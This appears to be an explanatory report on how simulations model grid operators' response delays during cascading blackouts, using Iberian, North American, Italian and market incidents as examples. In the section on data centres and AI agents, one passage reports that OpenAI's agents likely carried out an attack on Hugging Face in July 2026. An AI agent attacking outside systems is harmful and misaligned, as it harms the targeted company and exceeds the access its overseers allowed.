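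In this model, heat increases demand because people use more air conditioning, and it reduces how much power the lines can carry because they cool more slowly. The operator's screen, however, shows fixed line limits calculated for about 24 °C.

In one case on the Reliability Test System, a standard model grid with 73 connection points and 120 lines, the temperature rises by 10 °C around two of the points and demand there grows by half. One line then carries 1% more than its real limit but 15% less than the limit on the operator's screen. It fails after about 16 minutes. Without an operator, the cascade spreads until 35 lines and 19 generators have disconnected, and voltage collapses after three and a half hours.

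With an operator, the same cascade runs for about two and a half hours before any flow exceeds a fixed limit. At that point the next line would fail in 104.4 seconds. Redispatch takes 60 seconds, so it stops the cascade with only 44 seconds left. The operator would have far more time if the screen showed the lines' real limits.

A second case shows why prompt redispatch may not be enough. A line loaded just above its real limit, but 0.3% below its fixed limit, fails after 13 minutes. The next line fails 54 seconds later, too soon for a 60-second response. The operator then clears a third overload on time, but 24 minutes later a generator disconnects because it has to supply too much reactive power, the part of the power flow that supports voltage. In the end, 19 lines and 14 generators disconnect. Redispatch had corrected the flow of real power but did little for the grid's shortage of voltage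 support.

Khazeiynasab and Qi also ran 10,000 simulations with redispatch and 10,000 without, each with a temperature rise of 11 °C. Redispatch reduced the number of failed lines and generators, and giving the operator the real line limits reduced that number much further.

### Operators who have to contact each other

Schläpfer and colleagues represent each operator as a state machine, which is always in one of a few defined states, such as waiting for an alarm or working on a solution. An event or the passage of time moves the operator to another state.

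A tie-line connects the areas of two grid companies. When its flow reaches its limit, its protection device sends an alarm to both control rooms. The operators take 2 minutes to make contact, and the one responsible for the line then takes more time to find a solution. The researchers vary this second delay between experiments. For a line inside one area, there is no contact delay. The simulator solves the linear program only after these delays, using the grid's state at that moment, so the simulated operator acts late but has up-to-date information and makes no mistakes.

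Two minutes would have been too short an estimate for the Italian blackout. The model also leaves out limits on how quickly plants can change their output, so the correction takes effect as soon as the operator finds it.

The effect of a delay depends heavily on how lines fail. In this model, each line disconnects when its flow reaches a random threshold between 100% and 140% of its rating. A line with a 20% overload has a 50% chance of disconnecting at once. If it stays connected, it can carry that overload indefinitely, so waiting is dangerous only because demand may grow or other equipment may fail in the meantime and increase the flow. An hour's delay during a quiet period could therefore do no harm, whereas in models where lines heat up, a line with the same overload could fail within minutes.

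The simulator follows the grid through whole years, including repairs and the gradual reconnection of customers. Simulating about 1,000 years took 50 hours of computing. The simulator records three causes of lost supply: too little generation, a grid that has split into separate parts, and operators who disconnect customers to relieve an overloaded line. Because the last category counts the supply lost through operators' corrections, a simulated operator can't improve the results simply by disconnecting customers early.

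### A queue of commands for slow power plants

Yao and colleagues add the delay that Schläpfer and colleagues leave out. Each overload creates a redispatch command, which joins a queue and starts after a set delay. The plants then change their output gradually until they reach the new level or a newer command replaces the current one.

Suppose the operator delay is 10 minutes and a plant has to add 60 MW at 5 MW a minute. The overload occurs at minute 0, so the plant starts at minute 10 and would finish at minute 22. If another line fails at minute 6, the command responding to that failure takes effect at minute 16, when the plant has added only 30 MW. Until then, the plant follows a command prepared before the second failure, which may still help but could also send more power towards a line that is now overloaded.

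Each command in Yao and colleagues' model has the same delay however many commands come before it, unlike the alarms in the queue described earlier. Their operator can act on old information but is never overloaded.

To combine this slow process with fast protection, the simulator divides time into intervals of several minutes, each of which allows at most one slow failure, such as a line that sags into a tree. If line i fails at rate λ_i, the probability that it is the next to fail during an interval of length τ is

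P_i = (λ_i / Σλ)(1 − e^(−τΣλ))

where Σλ is the combined rate for all lines. With two vulnerable lines, rates of 0.02 and 0.01 a minute and an interval of 5 minutes, the probabilities are about 9% and 5%. The remaining 86% is the chance that neither fails.

After each failure, the simulator checks whether relays or emergency controls would act. If one of them disconnects another line, the simulator recalculates the flows and checks again, repeating this until no more automatic devices respond. It then simulates the interval over which redispatch and the next slow failure develop. It treats the whole fast sequence as part of the event that caused it. This is reasonable because such a sequence usually ends within seconds, so omitting its duration barely changes an interval of several minutes. This order of steps also prevents the operator from intervening partway through a series of relay actions.

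### HRA-OPF and the risk of a wrong correction

Kamyab, Labeau and Henneaux (2024) combine the optimised correction with the probability that an operator fails to carry it out. They call their method HRA-OPF (Human Reliability Analysis–Optimal Power Flow). Optimal power flow is the general name for calculations like the linear program above. HRA-OPF includes the estimated probability of operator failure in the risk of each outage scenario, whereas the Markov chain by Wang and colleagues used human error only to change the probability that a cascade stops.

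Kamyab and colleagues apply the method to two standard model grids, the Reliability Test System and the New England Test System. On each, they compare the risk of losing supply with no manual corrections, with perfect ones and with imperfect ones. The difference in risk between perfect and imperfect corrections is the risk added by human failure, including actions that make matters worse.

An extended version by Kamyab, Henneaux and Labeau (2024) separates failures of diagnosis from failures of action and allows a wider range of consequences. In a simple version of this calculation, the risk is

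R = (1 − p_d)(1 − p_a)R_s + p_d R_d + (1 − p_d)p_a R_a

where p_d is the probability of a failed diagnosis and p_a that of a failed action after a correct diagnosis. R_s, R_d and R_a are the expected losses after a success, a failed diagnosis and a failed action.

In an invented example, the grid loses an average of 50 MW after a successful correction, 400 MW when a failed diagnosis lets the cascade continue, and 600 MW after a badly executed correction. If the operator fails to diagnose the problem 10% of the time and badly executes 2% of the remaining corrections, the average loss is about 95 MW. This is nearly twice the loss with a perfect operator, although the operator succeeds 88% of the time. If harmful actions were frequent and severe enough, the grid would lose less with no operator.

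The extended study applies the method to the New England system and tests how much the results depend on the nominal probability of operator failure and on whether the grid can split into islands. The first test is particularly important because that value probably comes from nuclear plants rather than power grids.

### Late operators and fallible operators

An operator who is slow but never makes mistakes can have the same overall success rate as one who is fast but sometimes makes them, and the two can still fail in different cascades. For example, suppose that under Khazeiynasab and Qi's formula for failing lines, a cascade produces successive overloads of 10%, 25% and 40%, which leave the operator 100, 40 and 25 seconds to act. An operator who never makes a mistake but always needs 60 seconds will clear the first overload if it appears on the screen, but will be too late for the other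 two if it doesn't.

An operator who acts promptly but makes the wrong choice 20% of the time may fail at the first overload and still clear a later one. All three attempts fail in fewer than 1% of cascades if the errors are independent, but in 20% if they all come from one mistaken belief about the grid. A colleague who questions the diagnosis could help this operator more than an extra minute would. An operator who acts too late needs earlier warning or lines that can tolerate an overload for longer.

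The table compares how the simulators represent the delay, the decision, its execution and the harm an operator can cause. Only Yao and colleagues model the time plants need to change their output, but their operator makes no errors of judgement. *Stochastic Model for Power Grid Dynamics* includes such errors but has no separate delay for a correct response.

| Model | Delay | Decision quality | Execution | Possible harmful actions |
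|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPA-type models | None | Optimal | Instant | None through error |
| Zhai and colleagues | Until a chosen cascade step | Smallest squared change | Instant, once only | Unnecessary load shedding |
| Subramanyam and colleagues | No action during the hour simulated | None during the cascade | None | None |
| *Stochastic Model for Power Grid Dynamics* | None for a correct response | Random choice between disconnection, inaction and redispatch | Instant | Disconnecting a line that others depend on, or reconnecting one too early |
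| Khazeiynasab and Qi | 60 seconds | Simple rule, using fixed line limits | Complete after 60 seconds | Overloading another line while relieving the first |
| Schläpfer and colleagues | 2 minutes for contact, plus a variable solution time | Optimal for the grid at the time of action | Instant after the delay | None through error |
| Yao and colleagues | Set delay for each command | Optimal for the event that triggered it | Gradual, limited by the plants | Following an outdated command |
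| Kamyab and colleagues | Time pressure can cause failure | Optimal if the operator succeeds | Can fail separately from diagnosis in the extended version | Counter-productive corrections |

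## How can one simulation cover both milliseconds and minutes?

Simulating a 30-minute cascade at one millisecond per step takes 1.8 million steps, and at every step the program has to solve equations for all the generators and lines in the grid. Simulating 1,000 starting failures with 100 random operator delays each takes 180 billion steps. Little changes during most of these steps, because the grid is steady and the operators are still working out what to do.

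Longer time steps shorten the running time, but much less than proportionally. Dai, Preece and Panteli (2022), in *Benefits and Challenges of Dynamic Modelling of Cascading Failures in Power Systems*, simulated 1,000 pairs of initial failures on a test grid with 200 buses, or connection points. Their desktop computer needed about 20 hours with steps of 0.01 seconds and 15 hours with steps of 0.1 seconds. (The paper puts the saving at 37%, but its running times give 27%.) Average unserved demand was about 47 MW with either step length. With steps of 0.3 seconds it fell to under 40 MW, because the simulation missed some load shedding. The largest blackouts still appeared about as often.

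A grid with 2,000 buses has more than 2 million possible pairs of initial failures. Even if each run took only 53 seconds, as on the smaller grid, simulating them all would take over three years.

### Skipping the fast dynamics

A steady-state model calculates the flows the grid would settle into after each failure, then jumps to the next failure or operator action. Simulating half an hour with five failures might take only a dozen calculations. Most of the grid simulators described so far work roughly this way.

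The method assumes that the grid settles. *Cascading Failures in Power Grids* (Meyur, 2022) points out that steady-state models don't accurately capture voltage collapse or the loss of synchronism, in which groups of generators fall out of step with each other. They also miss oscillations, which can push a line's current past a relay's limit even if the final flow would be safe. And they can't show two controllers working against each other, because they calculate only the controllers' final states.

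Unlike a DC power flow calculation, an AC one includes voltage, but it sometimes finds no solution. The modeller then has to decide whether the grid has collapsed or the calculation has failed.

In *Dynamic Modeling of Cascading Failure in Power Systems*, Song, Cotilla-Sanchez and colleagues (2014) compared a DC steady-state model with their dynamic simulator, COSMIC, on a 2,383-bus model of the Polish grid. For each of 336 pairs of initial line failures, they divided the number of lines that failed in both models by the number that failed in either. The average overlap was 19% for whole cascades and 35% for the first ten failures. They conclude that the models largely agree early on, which seems too strong for an overlap of 35%.

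The DC model also disconnected about 27 lines per cascade, compared with fewer than 8 in COSMIC. Some of this difference probably comes from the choice of failure pairs, which were taken from earlier work that had used the DC model to find large cascades. But Dai and colleagues also found longer cascades in their steady-state model. They explain that it disconnects every overloaded line at once, whereas their dynamic model disconnects the most overloaded line first, and load shedding may then keep the others connected.

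In a study of operators, a steady-state model is easier to justify for the slow phase of a cascade than for the fast phase. The fast phase still matters, because it largely determines how many customers lose power when operators act too late.

### Continuous physics with discrete events

COSMIC is a hybrid model, which combines gradual changes with sudden ones:

dx/dt = f(t, x, y, z)

0 = g(t, x, y, z)

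Here x contains quantities that change gradually, such as generator speeds, y contains voltages and other quantities that adjust at once, and z contains the on-off states of the relays. The program advances x and y together until a measured quantity crosses a relay's threshold and the relay's timer runs out. It then estimates the time of the event, changes z, recalculates y and continues. The generator speeds keep their values when z changes, since a heavy rotor can't change speed instantly.

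An operator's action can enter the model in the same way. *Towards a Universal Approach for Identifying Cascading Failures of Power Grids* (2019) treats both manual operations and relay trips as events that separate one interval of continuous change from the next. A simulation could draw the operator's response time from a lognormal distribution, for example 11 minutes, and schedule the command after that delay.

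To save time, COSMIC varies its step between 5 milliseconds and 1 second. It shortens the step when the numerical error grows and lengthens it when the grid settles. A half-hour run with one minute of disturbance needs about 13,700 steps, compared with 360,000 at a constant 5 milliseconds. The saving disappears if a persistent oscillation keeps the steps short. Even the shortest step is too long to simulate some of the fast electronics in inverters.

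One of COSMIC's examples has a long wait followed by a very fast collapse. On a 39-bus test network, two lines fail at 3 seconds and the grid begins to oscillate. The current on another line keeps rising above and falling below its limit, so the timer on that line's relay keeps recovering. The relay disconnects the line at 54.78 seconds. Within the next second, five other lines disconnect, automatic devices shed load at two buses, and the grid splits into three parts, one of which blacks out.

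Some models save time by using dynamic equations just after each failure and steady-state calculations in between. The nested intervals of Yao and colleagues are similar. A model that switched to steady-state calculations 30 seconds after the initial failures would have missed the oscillation that delayed this relay, and might have missed the cascade too.

A weakness of dynamic models is that their equations sometimes can't be solved. When this happens for part of the grid, COSMIC counts that part as blacked out, as it did in about 3% of runs on the Polish grid. With one model of customer demand, the average loss was 644 MW, and a 2.5% chance of losing the whole 24,602 MW accounts for about 615 MW of that. Some of the numerical failures may be real voltage collapses, but the average is a poor measure of ordinary blackouts, because an operator who prevented every smaller blackout would reduce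 it by less than 5%.

### Specifying the automatic devices

Each device needs a quantity to measure, a threshold, a delay and an action. Song and colleagues use these settings:

| Device | Threshold | Delay | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance relay | 90% of the line's impedance | 0.5 s | Disconnects the line |
| Overcurrent relay | The middle of the line's three ratings | Shorter for larger overloads | Disconnects the line |
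| Temperature relay | Temperature at that same rating | None, but the line takes time to heat up | Disconnects the line |
| Undervoltage relay | 87% of normal voltage | 0.5 s | Sheds 25% of local demand |
| Underfrequency relay | 95% of normal frequency | 0.5 s | Sheds 25% of local demand |

The timers can determine which customers lose power. In a 9-bus example, voltage at one bus falls below the limit, and the relay there sheds load half a second later. A relay at a neighbouring bus starts its timer slightly after the first. The first relay's load shedding raises the voltage at the neighbouring bus before the second timer runs out, so the customers there stay connected.

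Relay settings vary widely between models. COSMIC's frequency threshold is 47.5 hertz on a European grid, while *Towards an Efficient Simulation Approach for Transmission Systems with ICT Infrastructures* (Sabot, Labeau and colleagues, 2023) starts load shedding at 49 hertz. COSMIC's temperature relay acts 60 seconds after a line's current jumps from its lowest rating to its highest, compared with the 15 minutes calculated for the Swiss line in 2003. A modeller who copies relay settings from another study may therefore also determine how long the operators have to act.

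The model needs control loops as well as relays. *Efficient Co-simulator Integration with Application to Smart Grids* (Aziz, Og and colleagues, 2026) simulates a tap changer, which adjusts a transformer's voltage in small steps. A sensor reports every 100 milliseconds, and the controller issues a decision every 200 milliseconds. The controller includes a deliberate delay of 60 milliseconds, and each communication link adds 15 milliseconds.

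Communication links can lose messages as well as delay them. *Transmission-and-Distribution Frequency Dynamic Co-Simulation Framework for Distributed Energy Resources Frequency Response* (2021) describes how to add both effects at the points where models exchange data. In Sabot and colleagues' network, data collectors wait up to 100 milliseconds for measurements and discard any that arrive later. If the same data fed a control room display, a slow link could leave gaps on the operator's screen.

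Power plants need rules for staying connected through a disturbance. *Assessing the impact of cyber attacks manipulating distributed energy resources* (2022) includes these ride-through rules for high and low voltage, along with the plants' own protection. A reconnection rule should specify the conditions, how long they must last and how many attempts the device makes. If a device disconnects and reconnects at the same voltage, the simulation may switch it on and off at every step.

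Because real relays sometimes malfunction, Meyur gives a random set of relays a hidden failure at the start of each run. One type of relay, for example, should act only when excess current flows in a particular direction. If its direction sensor has failed, it disconnects the line when excess current flows in either direction. The failure stays hidden until a disturbance produces that much current, when losing another line is most dangerous for the grid.

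### One exchange between a grid and an operator

In co-simulation, separate models run together, exchange data and share a clock, so the grid model can take short steps while the operator model waits. HELICS is a widely applicable framework for this. According to HELICS's *Timing Configuration*, each model requests a time, waits until HELICS grants one, reads new data, runs its calculation, publishes the results and requests another time.

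In this invented example, the grid model advances by 10 milliseconds at a time:

1. At 100.00 seconds, a line becomes overloaded and the grid model publishes an alarm.
2. The operator model has requested the latest possible time, which means that it has nothing to do until new data arrives. HELICS therefore grants it 100.00 seconds. It reads the alarm, draws a response time of 600 seconds and requests 700.00.
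3. At 412.35 seconds, a relay's timer runs out. The grid model disconnects a second line, recalculates the flows and publishes the change.
4. HELICS grants the operator model 412.35 seconds instead of 700.00, because new data has arrived. The modeller's rules determine whether the operator starts a new diagnosis. Here the operator keeps to the original plan, so the model requests 700.00 again.
5. At 700.00 seconds, the operator model publishes a command to reduce a power plant's output by 100 MW.
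6. The grid model receives the command at its next step, 700.01 seconds, and the plant starts to reduce its output.

The grid model takes 60,000 steps during those ten minutes, while the operator model runs only three times.

If the modeller marks the operator model as "uninterruptible", HELICS grants it only the times it requests, so the second alarm goes unread for nearly five minutes. HELICS's *Exercises in Co-simulation timing* gives a simpler example of a model that can run only at even-numbered times and requests time 6. New data published at time 3 reaches the model at time 4 if it is interruptible and at time 6 if it isn't.

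HELICS can also let models exchange values repeatedly at the same simulated time, as *Interoperability of Electric Drive Models using HELICS* (2026) explains. This helps when two physical models must converge on a shared voltage or current before the clock advances, but it isn't needed for an operator's command.

### Delays and changes of order that the clock creates

When models exchange data only at fixed intervals, an event in one model does not affect the others until the next exchange. *Real-Time T&D Co-Simulation for Testing Grid Impact of High DER Participation* (2023) demonstrates this with two linked grid models. A voltage change that occurred 0.1 seconds before an exchange took 0.1 seconds to reach the other model. When the same change just missed an exchange, it took almost a full interval.

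Some links take more than one step to pass on a change. In *Novel Real-Time EMT-TS Modeling Architecture for Feeder Blackstart Simulations* (2021), the longest delay between a fast and a slow electrical model is

2T_slow + T_fast

where T_slow and T_fast are their step lengths. Raising the slow model's step from 1 to 10 milliseconds raised the longest delay from 2.1 to 20.1 milliseconds. Smoothing the exchanged values also considerably reduced the swings in voltage and frequency after a change in load. A relay set close to the peak of such a swing might act in the unsmoothed simulation but not in the smoothed one.

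If a grid model and an operator model exchange data every 10 seconds, an alarm waits 5 seconds on average to reach the operator, and the operator's command waits another 5 on average to reach the grid. This 10-second delay hardly matters for an operator who takes ten minutes to respond, but it would make a relay with a half-second timer useless. Relays therefore belong in the same model as the lines they protect, or in a model that exchanges data with it very frequently.

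Even a short delay can reverse the order of events. Suppose the models exchange data every 5 seconds, the operator issues a command at 901 seconds, and a relay in the grid model is due to disconnect a line at 902 seconds. The command doesn't reach the grid model until 905 seconds, so the relay disconnects a line that the operator should have had a chance to save.

Events can also be lost between a model's steps. In *Smart Grid Co-Simulation with MOSAIK and HLA*, Steinbrink, van der Meer and colleagues (2018) note that a model with fixed steps receives only the latest message sent since its previous step. If a line disconnects and reconnects between two exchanges, the operator model gets no sign of either change. The paper's test case linked a wind turbine to a controller that turns the blades when the rotor runs too fast. In one version, the turbine model ran in steps of 0.02 seconds and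 the controller in steps of 0.015 seconds, so the two coincided only every 0.06 seconds.

The simulation also needs a rule for ordering events with the same timestamp. In the tap-changer simulation, a sensor reading and a command to change the voltage can occur at the same moment. Aziz and colleagues process the reading first and apply the command at the next step, because real voltage control also has a delay. When an operator's command coincides with a relay trip, the order may determine whether the line stays in service.

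Exchanging data only when something happens avoids many of these errors and can be faster. Aziz and colleagues cut the computing time for a 40-second run on a small network from over 9 seconds to under 2 by skipping steps without events. The gain is smaller when events are frequent. Sabot and colleagues estimate that 39 grid sensors, each reporting 30 times a second, would require an exchange about every 0.3 milliseconds, so they limited how often the communication model could trigger one.

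Sabot and colleagues also tried replacing the co-simulation with separate runs. The communication model produces a distribution of delays, which goes into the grid model. If the grid's response creates enough extra messages to change the delays, the process repeats. At a precision of 1 millisecond, this took 7 seconds, compared with 16 seconds for co-simulation. They had originally reported a much larger gap, but it came partly from a software bug, and they say in their correction that the remaining saving may not justify the extra complexity.

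The same approach could work for operators, since a response-time distribution is also a substitute for a detailed model. The modeller would have to check whether the simulated cascade produced more alarms than the distribution was based on and, if it did, repeat the run with longer delays.

### Real people at clock speed

A simulator with real operators has to run in real time. *Simulation-based Validation of Smart Grids* (2017) defines a real-time simulation as one in which each fixed time step takes exactly as long as the time it represents. The calculations for a one-millisecond step must therefore finish within a millisecond, so a large grid may need simpler equations or longer steps.

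The simulation's clock doesn't have to be exact for a human operator. According to HELICS's *Federate Timing*, HELICS by default lets simulated time run up to 0.2 seconds behind real time before it intervenes, and tolerances below 0.005 seconds aren't very accurate on an ordinary computer. An operator would hardly notice an error of 0.2 seconds, but a physical relay connected to the simulator could act at the wrong moment.

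*W4IPS* (2019) presents a web-based grid simulator in which several people can join remotely and play different roles at once. A participant in charge of generators can view the generators' output and voltage in a table and change both. The paper calls the human factor hard to quantify and test, and proposes adding physical devices to create a testbed that combines people and hardware. Real relays could then respond in milliseconds and real operators in minutes, on the same clock.

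Such a testbed would produce very few trials. Twenty crews doing three half-hour scenarios each would need 30 hours of simulator time, not counting briefings and breaks, and would yield 60 results. If 3% of responses are late, there is a 16% chance that none of the 60 would be late. The fastest version of the tap-changer simulation ran more than 20 times faster than real time, which would fit a half-hour scenario into about 90 seconds, but real operators can't work that fast.

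### How close published simulations have come

*A cyber-physical digital twin approach to replicating realistic multi-stage cyberattacks* (2024) states that a combined simulation needs both small time steps for the grid and communications and a representation of how the grid operator reacts to changing conditions. Published simulations usually meet one of these requirements much better than the other.

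*The Impact of Operators' Performance in the Reliability of Cyber-Physical Power Distribution* combines electrical failures, communication failures and operators' response times in one simulation. But it generates failures far apart and never several at once, so its operators don't have to deal with a cascade. It also uses the durations of failures and responses rather than fixed steps of milliseconds.

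The extreme-heat simulator described earlier comes closer to covering both timescales, with delays from 0.2 to 60 seconds on one clock. Redispatch reduced the number of failures in that simulator, but its simulated operator always takes one minute, much less than the Swiss and Italian operators took in 2003. The nuclear crew simulations model people more realistically, but they cover a single plant, whose physics differs from a power grid's.

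None of these simulations combines detailed grid dynamics with a realistic operator. A workable grid version could use dynamic calculations for a minute after each failure and steady-state ones while the operators think. A minute should usually be enough, because Dai and colleagues say that fast behaviour and relay actions usually finish within that time. At 5 milliseconds per step, five failures would need about 60,000 dynamic steps. The 39-bus cascade began 52 seconds after the initial failures, so the dynamic calculations would only just have caught its start.

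## What do real incidents show about how long operators take?

Investigators spent almost a year reconstructing the Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025, and ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) gives the times of its main events to the second. Even with these timings, the time available to the operators could be about 30 minutes, 84 seconds or 27 seconds, depending on which event you count from.

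### The half hour before the Iberian blackout

At 12:03, voltage, frequency and power flows in Iberia began to swing up and down about 0.6 times a second. The swing lasted about five minutes, and *The 2025 Iberian Blackout* (Bialek, 2026) attributes it to the controls of one renewable power plant. A slower swing followed from 12:19 to 12:22, in which generators in Iberia moved against generators in eastern Europe. Operators have a set of agreed countermeasures for such swings. They reconnected idle lines, reduced exports to France and Portugal, and fixed the flow on the direct-current link to France, according to the Spanish grid company Red Eléctrica's own account, *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025).

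These countermeasures also raised the voltage. A heavily loaded line absorbs reactive power, which holds voltage down, while a lightly loaded line produces it. Spain now had less power flowing over more lines. The operators responded to the rising voltage from 12:22 by connecting shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power. They also arranged to start another gas-fired plant, which needed an hour and a half and would have been ready at 14:00.

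The decisive voltage rise began at 12:32:00. POWER Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that large renewable plants reduced their output by about 500 MW. Spanish rules required these plants to absorb reactive power in proportion to their output, so they absorbed less and the voltage climbed. At 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada disconnected, along with 355 MW of generation. Another 727 MW disconnected at 12:33:16, and 928 MW more within the next two seconds. Each loss raised the voltage and set off the next. Automatic load shedding worked as designed to counter falling frequency, but disconnecting customers raises voltage further. The last link to France opened at 12:33:24.

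### Choosing when the clock starts

The last column below uses the illustrative operator from the earlier examples, with a median response time of 10 minutes and σ = 0.6.

| Clock starts | Event | Time until 12:33:24 | Chance of acting too late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:30 | First significant voltage variations | About 2 hours | Under 0.01% |
| 12:03 | First swing | About 30 minutes | 3% |
| 12:22 | Operators start connecting reactors | About 11 minutes | About 40% |
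| 12:32:00 | Decisive voltage rise | 84 seconds | Over 99.9% |
| 12:32:57 | First major disconnection | 27 seconds | Almost 100% |

Depending on the start time, a modeller can therefore use the same blackout to argue that operators had plenty of time or none. For a model of voltage control, 12:22 is probably the best start time, because operators were by then acting on the rising voltage. 12:03 suits a model of how they handle swings. The two latest start times are useful mainly for judging automation.

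The end of the window is also uncertain. *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (Gouverneur, 2025) places the point of no return after the disconnections at 12:33:18. Ending the window there shortens it by six seconds, which hardly matters for a 30-minute window but is more than a fifth of a 27-second one.

Operators also need to be able to detect a warning sign in time to act on it. Just before the Granada transformer disconnected, the voltage on the transmission side was 417.9 kilovolts (kV), well below Spain's limit of 435 kV, so an alarm set at that limit would not have sounded there. According to a passage of the final report reproduced in *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (2026), Spain's voltage was more than 10% above normal for only 16 seconds.

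Operators also have to start some remedies earlier than others. To have the extra gas-fired plant running by 12:32, they would have had to order it at about 11:00, an hour before the first large swing. Even the 30-minute window, which was long enough to connect reactors, was far too short to get the plant running.

It is also unclear when the operators' response to the swings took effect. ENTSO-E credits the countermeasures with damping them. But Red Eléctrica says that a power plant, not the grid's natural behaviour, caused the faster swing, which stopped once the plant had settled. The American research institute EPRI estimates in its *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) that damping stayed close to zero, and concludes that the countermeasures treated the symptoms. The Spanish power companies Iberdrola and Endesa paid for that review, and Red Eléctrica was defending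 its own operators, so both sources had an interest in the answer. A researcher who recorded the end of the faster swing as a successful five-minute response could be measuring how long the plant took to settle rather than how long the operators' response took to work.

### Reactors that operators switched by hand

At 12:32, about 58% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was in service. Operators had disconnected some reactors during the swings, when voltage was low, and were reconnecting them one by one. ENTSO-E concludes that they could not connect the rest in time because manual switching needs processing time. The operators had recognised the problem but were still correcting it when the grid collapsed.

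The operators had also been busy that morning. EPRI counts more than a hundred manual switching actions that affected voltage. EPRI also says the software that helps operators assess the grid typically updates every 5 or 10 minutes, unless an event or an operator triggers it sooner. A scheduled update had a 28% chance of falling within the final 84 seconds if the software ran every 5 minutes, and a 14% chance if it ran every 10. According to pv magazine, the operators also had no live view of the gap between the reactive power the grid needed and what generators supplied.

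POWER Magazine reports that the panel recommended that grid companies control shunt reactors automatically. Enlit's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* (2026) reports a softer recommendation, that the companies analyse such situations in detail and consider a common European approach where appropriate.

An automatic switch would need its own deliberate delay. The slower swing took almost five seconds per cycle, so a device that reacted within a second might have connected and disconnected a reactor on every cycle. With a delay of 10 to 20 seconds, the switch would not have responded to individual cycles and would still have acted well before 12:32:57.

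It is less certain that the missing reactors would have been enough. In *The blackout of the Iberian Peninsula on April 28, 2025*, Rouco (2026) simulated how much generation the grid could lose before voltage rose uncontrollably. The margin at one substation was 1,268 MW. It increased to 2,964 MW when he reversed the line and reactor switching that operators did between 12:00 and 12:30, well above the 1,635 MW he counts in the three main disconnections. But he reversed both kinds of switching together, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the reactors, and the operators had reconnected the lines to control the swings. Endesa and Iberdrola commissioned this study as well. Red Eléctrica puts more weight on conventional plants that failed to absorb as much reactive power as they should have.

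### Where the time went in 2003 and 2011

In the blackouts of 2003 and 2011, most of the time operators had to act passed before they understood the problem. The *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (US-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, 2004) says the Ohio utility's alarm software failed at 14:14. Three of the utility's 345-kilovolt lines then failed at 15:05, 15:32 and 15:41. An operator did not tell the computer staff that something was seriously wrong with the displays until 15:42. The decisive line failed at 16:05:57.

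The Ohio operators had an hour from the first of those failures, but only 24 minutes from when they realised they couldn't trust their screens. The Task Force calculated that disconnecting 1,500 MW of customers around Cleveland and Akron before 16:05:57 would have prevented the wider blackout. Nobody did so, so we can't know how long the operators would have needed.

In the Italian blackout, the Swiss operators recognised the first line failure within ten minutes, but UCTE criticised them for a lack of urgency about the overloaded second line and for requesting an inadequate countermeasure. Italy reduced its imports 20 minutes after the first failure, and the second line failed four minutes later. A database could record this as a response completed in 20 minutes or as no adequate response within 24 minutes. The latter is more useful for a model in which the action has to prevent an overloaded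 line from failing.

In the 2011 blackout in Arizona and Southern California, operators had only the 11 minutes mentioned earlier. In *Arizona-Southern California Outages on September 8, 2011*, the US energy regulator FERC and NERC (2012) put the first line failure at 15:27:39. Transformers in a neighbouring company's grid overloaded and disconnected within a minute. Operators in Arizona believed they could soon return the line to service, not realising that the electrical angle between its ends had grown too large. Operators in each control room had a poor view of neighbouring grids, so they could all have responded quickly to what they saw and still missed the cascade.

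### Two market failures with very different clocks

In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, an automatic trading pause ended the fall before people could. According to the US market regulators' report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (CFTC and SEC, 2010), a large trader started an automated selling program at 14:32, and prices of a major stock-index future fell steeply from 14:41. At 14:45:28 the exchange's system paused trading for five seconds, and prices then began to recover. The people supervising the market had about 13 minutes to act after the program started, or about four and a half after the steep fall began. Because the pause came first, the incident doesn't show how long they would have taken.

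The SEC's 2013 order against the trading firm Knight Capital describes how staff took about 45 minutes to stop faulty software that began flooding the market with orders at the 09:30 opening on 1 August 2012. The firm lost more than $460 million. Knight's system had sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error, starting at 08:01, but the firm had not designed these messages as alarms and staff generally did not read them. Measured from the first email, the response took about 2 hours 15 minutes.

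During those 45 minutes, Knight's staff removed the new software from seven servers where it was working correctly. This made the problem worse, because the old faulty code then ran on those servers too. The time to the first action would be a misleading measure here, since that action was harmful.

### Data centres and AI agents

Large computer loads can now disconnect as quickly as generators. On 10 July 2024, a damaged 230-kilovolt line in the eastern United States caused six short circuits in 82 seconds. An incident review by NERC (2025) found that data centres drawing about 1,500 MW responded by switching to their own backup supplies. The sudden loss of demand raised voltage and frequency. Grid operators had no chance to prevent the loss, but they had time to respond by bringing the voltage back to normal.

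*3 GW Off PJM, Again* (Savalia, 2026) reports a loss twice as large in 2026, when data centres dropped 3,000 MW of load within seconds from the grid that PJM runs in the eastern United States. In a model of operators, it is better to measure time from such a loss than up to it.

The public dates for incidents involving AI agents are much coarser. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, lasted from 11 to 13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, five days after it began, and OpenAI found on 20 July, nine days after it began, that its own agents had likely carried it out. Neither date shows when anyone first noticed the attack or contained it.

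The table brings together the times that a modeller would need. Times are local.

| Incident | First sign | Recognition | Action | End of window | Missing data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iberia, 2025 | 12:03 (swings), 12:22 (rising voltage) | By 12:22 for voltage | Connecting reactors from 12:22, unfinished | About 12:33:18 | Time to connect the remaining reactors; many generators' fault records |
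| North America, 2003 | 15:05 | 15:42, for the failed displays | None adequate | 16:05:57 | Time an adequate response would have taken |
| Italy, 2003 | 03:01 | By 03:11 | Imports reduced by about 03:21 | 03:25:21 | Time an adequate response would have taken |
| US Southwest, 2011 | 15:27:39 | Partial; each company saw its own area | None adequate | About 15:38 | Time an adequate response would have taken |
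| Flash Crash, 2010 | 14:32 or 14:41 | Unknown | Automatic pause at 14:45:28 | 14:45:28 | Any human response time |
| Knight Capital, 2012 | 08:01 (emails), 09:30 (orders) | Between 09:30 and 10:15 | Harmful change, then stopped at about 10:15 | No single deadline; losses kept growing | Exact times of recognition and of the harmful change |
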